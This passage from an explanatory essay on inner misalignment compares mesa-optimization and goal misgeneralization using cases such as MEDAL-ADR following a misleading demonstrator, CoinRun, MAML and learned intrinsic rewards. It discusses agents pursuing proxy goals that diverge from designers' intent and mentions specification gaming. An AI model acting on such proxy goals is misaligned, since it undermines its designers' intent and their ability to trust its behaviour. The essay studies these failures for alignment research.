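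$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x .$$

As an illustration, take $P=100$ and $f(x)=x^2$. The best $x$ is then $N/2$, until the cost uses up the whole budget at $x=10$:

| Kinds of situation, $N$ | Best amount of search on the spot, $x$ | Advance tuning per situation | Total per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

When a network faces only one kind of situation, nearly all the work goes into tuning it in advance, and it mostly gives fixed responses. With twenty kinds, training does best to put all the work into a network that searches. Hubinger and colleagues admit that this model makes many questionable assumptions. They also expect mesa-optimization to be more likely in networks with memory, because they can store intermediate results.

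MEDAL-ADR has a memory, and its worlds vary a great deal, but its demonstrator removes much of the variety that the argument relies on. Five spheres allow twelve circuits, so an agent working alone would need twelve different routes. An agent accompanied by a bot that is always right needs only one rule for all twelve, which is to follow the bot.

### Comparing the cases

Shah and colleagues adopt three terms that Ortega and others proposed in 2018:

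- The ideal objective is what the designers wish for.
- The design objective is the one they actually use to build the system.
- The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does.

Specification gaming comes from outer misalignment, a gap between the ideal and design objectives. Goal misgeneralization comes from inner misalignment, a gap between the design and revealed objectives. Shah and colleagues define goals relative to a setting, so a system can have several revealed objectives.

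The design objective corresponds roughly to Hubinger and colleagues' base objective. The revealed objective corresponds to their behavioural objective, which a perfect method of inferring goals from behaviour would recover. The mesa-objective has no counterpart among the three terms, because it is a fact about the network's internal workings.

An agent that falls over also departs from the design objective, so a gap between design and behaviour is not enough for goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring capability. Langosco and colleagues exclude them by asking whether the agent's path looks more like the work of a goal-seeking agent than of a device with no aim. If it does, their method ranks the candidate rewards $R$ by how well they explain the path $\tau$:

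$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R\mid\tau)\;\propto\;p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R).$$

If two rewards make the path equally likely, observing that path doesn't change how plausible one reward is relative to the other. The method identifies a plausible revealed objective, but even very high confidence in that objective would not show that the network searches for anything.

The table below applies these distinctions to the main cases. For contrast, the last row adds a system whose inner objective is a separate network. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained that network to supply the rewards from which new agents learn.

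| Case | Outer objective | Inner process | Change at test | Goal the behaviour suggests | Evidence for an internal objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDAL-ADR with an anti-expert | Reward for correct spheres, plus the attention loss | Memory of the partner's route | Partner's order is wrong | Do what the partner does | Slight: one unit may anticipate reward |
| CoinRun agent | Reward for the coin | None, as it has no memory | Coin is elsewhere | Move right | Mixed: its reward estimate peaks at the wall, but its actions carry it through |
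| Ideal learner on two-armed bandits | Total reward | A tally of wins and losses | Payouts outside the training range | Stay with an arm that usually pays | None needed: a tally and a fixed rule are enough |
| MAML in sparse navigation | Reward after adaptation | Gradient steps on the new task's reward | Goals in another area | Search where goals used to be | Explicit, because programmers wrote it |
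| Gopher | Prediction of text | Reading the prompt | No unknowns | Ask at least one question | None: predicting the text explains it too |
| Language models that inherit a drifted run | Prediction of text, then further training | Reading the context | Another agent's actions fill the context | Continue that agent's behaviour | Unclear: some named the right goal but only partly pursued it |
| System of Zheng and colleagues | Total reward over a lifetime | Gradient steps on a learned reward | New actions or a new learning algorithm | Explore, then exploit what pays | Explicit: researchers can plot the learned reward |

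MAML and Zheng and colleagues' system clearly have an explicit objective in the inner loop, and people built the optimizer that uses it. MAML's inner objective was the correct reward for the new task, but MAML still failed in sparse navigation because its starting weights kept the agent in an area with no reward to learn from. An explicit and correct inner objective is therefore not enough for good generalisation.

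### Was MEDAL-ADR's specification correct?

Shah and colleagues treat MEDAL-ADR's specification as correct because the agent earned reward only for visiting spheres in the right order. But the attention loss and the curriculum also shaped the agent, and both favoured attending to the demonstrator.

Shah and colleagues describe the design objective as whatever the designers actually use to build the system. Read literally, that includes the attention loss, which was part of the sum that training minimised, with a weight of 10. This loss may also have been lower for agents that followed their partner closely. Obstacles block the agent's scanner, and fewer rays hit a distant partner, so a partner's position is probably easier to predict from nearby. Of two agents that earned the same reward, the one that stayed closer could then have had the better total score.

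Langosco and colleagues' account of which proxies agents learn supports the same conclusion. They expect these proxies to be easier to learn than the intended objective, for instance because they give more frequent feedback or use features that training already favours. A visible partner provides guidance at every step, whereas the agent receives reward only when it enters a sphere. The attention loss made the partner's position even easier for the network to use.

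The case against counting the attention loss is that it does not directly teach the agent to follow its partner. The agent's memory feeds three separate parts, which choose actions, estimate future reward and predict the partner's position. The attention loss trains the predicting part and the layers that all three share. It takes the agent's actions as recorded data, so even if close followers had a lower loss, it would not reward the movements that brought them close. An agent trying to avoid an unreliable partner would also need to know where the partner was.

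*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* counts the attention loss as one of the agent's "representational and experiential biases" and says that, given these biases, reward alone is enough to teach cultural transmission. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' idea of reachability. Training improves a network in small steps, so it can miss a good solution if the steps towards it do not raise the score. Without the attention loss, the agents never learned to follow, although following would have earned the same reward as it did with the loss. The loss seems to have made that solution reachable without making it more valuable, which strengthens the case against counting the loss as part of the goal.

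The curriculum is harder to discount because the outer objective is an average over training tasks, and whoever chooses the tasks determines what the average favours. The team chose them by CT score and required the snapshot it analysed to score at least 0.80. Hubinger and colleagues define the base objective as the criterion for selecting among possible systems. People made the final selection here, but the CT score was part of their criterion.

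The requirement also ruled out the kind of agent that Shah and colleagues wanted. Suppose an agent matches the expert's score $E$ whenever it has seen a demonstration. Its CT score is then

$$\mathrm{CT}=1-\frac{A_{\text{solo}}}{E},$$

so a score of at least 0.80 means that the agent earns no more than a fifth of the expert's score alone. An agent that could leave a bad partner and find the correct order by exploring could probably do the same with no partner at all. It would score well alone, and the team's requirement would reject it.

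The usual test for a faulty specification is to score the bad behaviour with the criterion used in training. Here the test gives conflicting results, because an agent that follows the anti-expert and remembers the route earns a terrible reward but a perfect CT score.

The team's use of the CT score may help explain why MEDAL-ADR could not find an order alone, but it does not explain why the agent kept collecting penalties. The team never used the score to update weights, and never calculated it with a misleading bot during training. An agent that stopped moving after a few penalties beside such a bot would therefore have had the same CT score in training as one that kept following.

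Whether the specification was correct also depends on whose wishes define the ideal objective. Shah and colleagues describe the intended goal as navigating to rewarding points. The team that built MEDAL-ADR wanted an agent that learned from others, so by their standard its reliance on a demonstrator was a success, but even they regarded the copying of wrong routes as misgeneralisation. The reward was correct, but "correct specification" is too strong if the term covers the choice of tasks and of the final agent. The specification partly explains why the agent did not learn to explore, but its persistence in following the demonstrator is still a failure of generalisation.

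### Does following need an inner objective?

A simple rule would reproduce most of MEDAL-ADR's behaviour with its partners: follow the visible partner, and when none is visible, repeat the last route. An agent using this rule never compares one option with another. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about evolution, which selected plants for fitness without giving them any process that searches for ways to increase it.

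The team found units in the network that register the partner's presence and the agent's entry into a sphere. Such units might exist either in an agent that compared plans or in one that only followed the rule.

The training algorithm, on the other hand, did compare options. In each state it drew 100 candidate actions, $a_i$, and weighted them by their estimated future reward, $Q$:

$$q_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a_i,s)}{T}\right).$$

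The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the weights favour the best candidates. The algorithm then changes the network to make the heavily weighted actions more likely. This search is guided by an explicit score, but it happens in the outer loop. The trained network produces its actions directly and does not need to compare candidates again.

MEDAL-ADR's network might still perform search, since getting around obstacles could involve some planning, but nobody has tested for this. If the agent does have a mesa-objective, it must fill in part of that objective anew in each episode, because the rewarded order is hidden and changes. Hubinger and colleagues note that a mesa-optimizer doesn't need to store the whole base objective if it can read parts of it from its environment. MEDAL-ADR's objective could then be "visit the spheres in the rewarded order, which is the order my partner shows". This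 objective would be right throughout training and would fail only because the agent took the order from the wrong source.

Memory networks that learn from their own rewards are better candidates for mesa-optimizers. In 2018 a group at DeepMind led by the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick described how a second learning algorithm can arise in the activity of such a network without anyone designing it. In 2020 this work set off a debate among AI safety researchers, some of whom took it as evidence that mesa-optimization is likely and hard to avoid.

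Sceptics replied that the result followed from basic theory. When an agent cannot observe everything that matters, a good policy has to depend on what the agent has observed so far, so its behaviour will improve within an episode. They accepted that this could be called learning, but not that it was new evidence about what happens inside the network. Some of the tasks did not seem to require an elaborate strategy, since an agent could do fairly well by choosing at random 10% of the time and otherwise choosing the option that had recently given the most reward.

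Evidence suggests that the trained networks learn something better than this rule of thumb. Mikulik and colleagues found that such networks behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesian learners. *Meta-learners’ learning dynamics are unlike learners’* (2019) adds evidence from regression and bandit problems. Ordinary deep learning and reinforcement learning systems discover the structure of these problems in stages, but LSTM networks that had already learned to learn picked up almost all of it at once, as a Bayesian would.

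The inner loop is therefore more than a copy of the outer one, but it may not be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. For example, the ideal agent on the two-armed bandit only keeps a tally and uses it to choose which arm to pull. It earns as much on average as any agent can, without searching through anything.

Harder tasks may well favour planning. Botvinick's group designed an experiment to distinguish planning from simpler learning and interpreted the result as evidence of planning. But a network could also learn the right response to each history without simulating consequences, so its choices are only indirect evidence of planning. Inspecting the network's internals is difficult too because, as Hubinger and colleagues concede, there is no general and precise definition of an optimizer.

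### An inner objective that researchers can plot

Zheng and colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving the inner objective a network of its own. Each agent in their experiments has a "lifetime" of many episodes, which it starts with random policy weights $\theta$. It does not train directly on the task's reward. It trains on the output of a second network, $r_\eta$, which reads the history of the lifetime so far, $\tau$, including the task's rewards. The outer loop adjusts that network's weights, $\eta$, over many lifetimes to raise the total task reward, $G^{\text{life}}$. In outline, the two updates are

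$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \bar\gamma^{\,t}\,r_\eta(\tau_{t+1})\Big],\qquad \eta\leftarrow\eta+\beta\,\nabla_\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[G^{\text{life}}\big],$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes and $\bar\gamma$ is a discount factor. Zheng and colleagues describe the system as a version of RL² with its parameters split in two. The learned reward captures what the agent should try to do, and the policy captures how to do it.

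One of their grid worlds contains three objects, A, B and C. In each lifetime, the program draws a reward for A between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. Plots of the learned reward show that it encouraged the agent to try A and C in the early episodes and then keep returning to the better one. It discouraged visits to B throughout.

In another version, A and C swapped rewards every 250 episodes. Shortly before each swap, the learned reward began to penalise the agent for visiting the currently best object. The agent's choices became less predictable, and it adapted faster to the swap.

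The learned reward also worked for new agents unlike those it was trained with: agents with reversed controls, agents that could also move diagonally, and agents that used a different learning algorithm. RL² did better than this system under the original conditions because it started with a useful policy, but it did poorly when the controls were reversed.

The plots also show where such a reward might generalise badly. B's reward is never above C's in training, so ruling B out does not lower the return that the outer loop maximises. If B gave a reward of 1 at test time, an agent that followed the learned reward might never discover this. This resembles MEDAL-ADR's training, in which ignoring the possibility of a bad demonstrator did not reduce the agent's reward. But here researchers could check in advance by giving the reward network an invented history in which B gave a reward of 1 and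 seeing whether it still discouraged B. Zheng and colleagues do not report such a test.

Inspecting the learned reward does not fully reveal what an agent trained on it has learned. If the best object always lay in the same corner during a lifetime, the policy might learn to go to that corner instead of to the object. The plot of the learned reward would show what the inner loop was rewarding, but not that the policy had learned to go to the corner.

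### Whether an agent should inherit its reward as a goal

The same gap between a reward and what a policy learns from it underlies an objection to the idea of a mismatch between outer and inner objectives. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent's behaviour during training, but that we shouldn't expect the agent to adopt it as a goal. In the basic policy gradient, for example, the total reward only sets how strongly each update reinforces the actions the agent took. The formula doesn't put a description of the reward into the network. On this view, we should ask which behaviour earned MEDAL-ADR reward in training, not why it failed to adopt the reward as a goal. Following a visible bot earned reward consistently.

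The objection usefully corrects loose talk of an agent "learning the wrong reward", but it is weaker against the definitions. Hubinger and colleagues define the mesa-objective as whatever objective performed well in training, which need not be the base objective. Shah and colleagues compare an agent's behaviour with what its designers intended, and do not require the network to contain any goal. MEDAL-ADR's behaviour beside the anti-expert is just as harmful under either description.

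A difference between the outer and inner objectives can sometimes be useful. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work which found that agents with limited experience or computing power often get more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it. Zheng and colleagues' system did well partly because its learned reward sometimes penalised the choice that currently gave the most true reward.

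An agent's training tasks also affect how closely it learns to track reward. Wang and colleagues' bandit agents could find the good arm only through their rewards, so training favoured policies that responded to every win and loss. MEDAL-ADR also received its reward as an input, but while a bot was visible it could do well by watching the bot. Its training never included an episode in which it would have earned more reward by relying on its penalties rather than on the bot.
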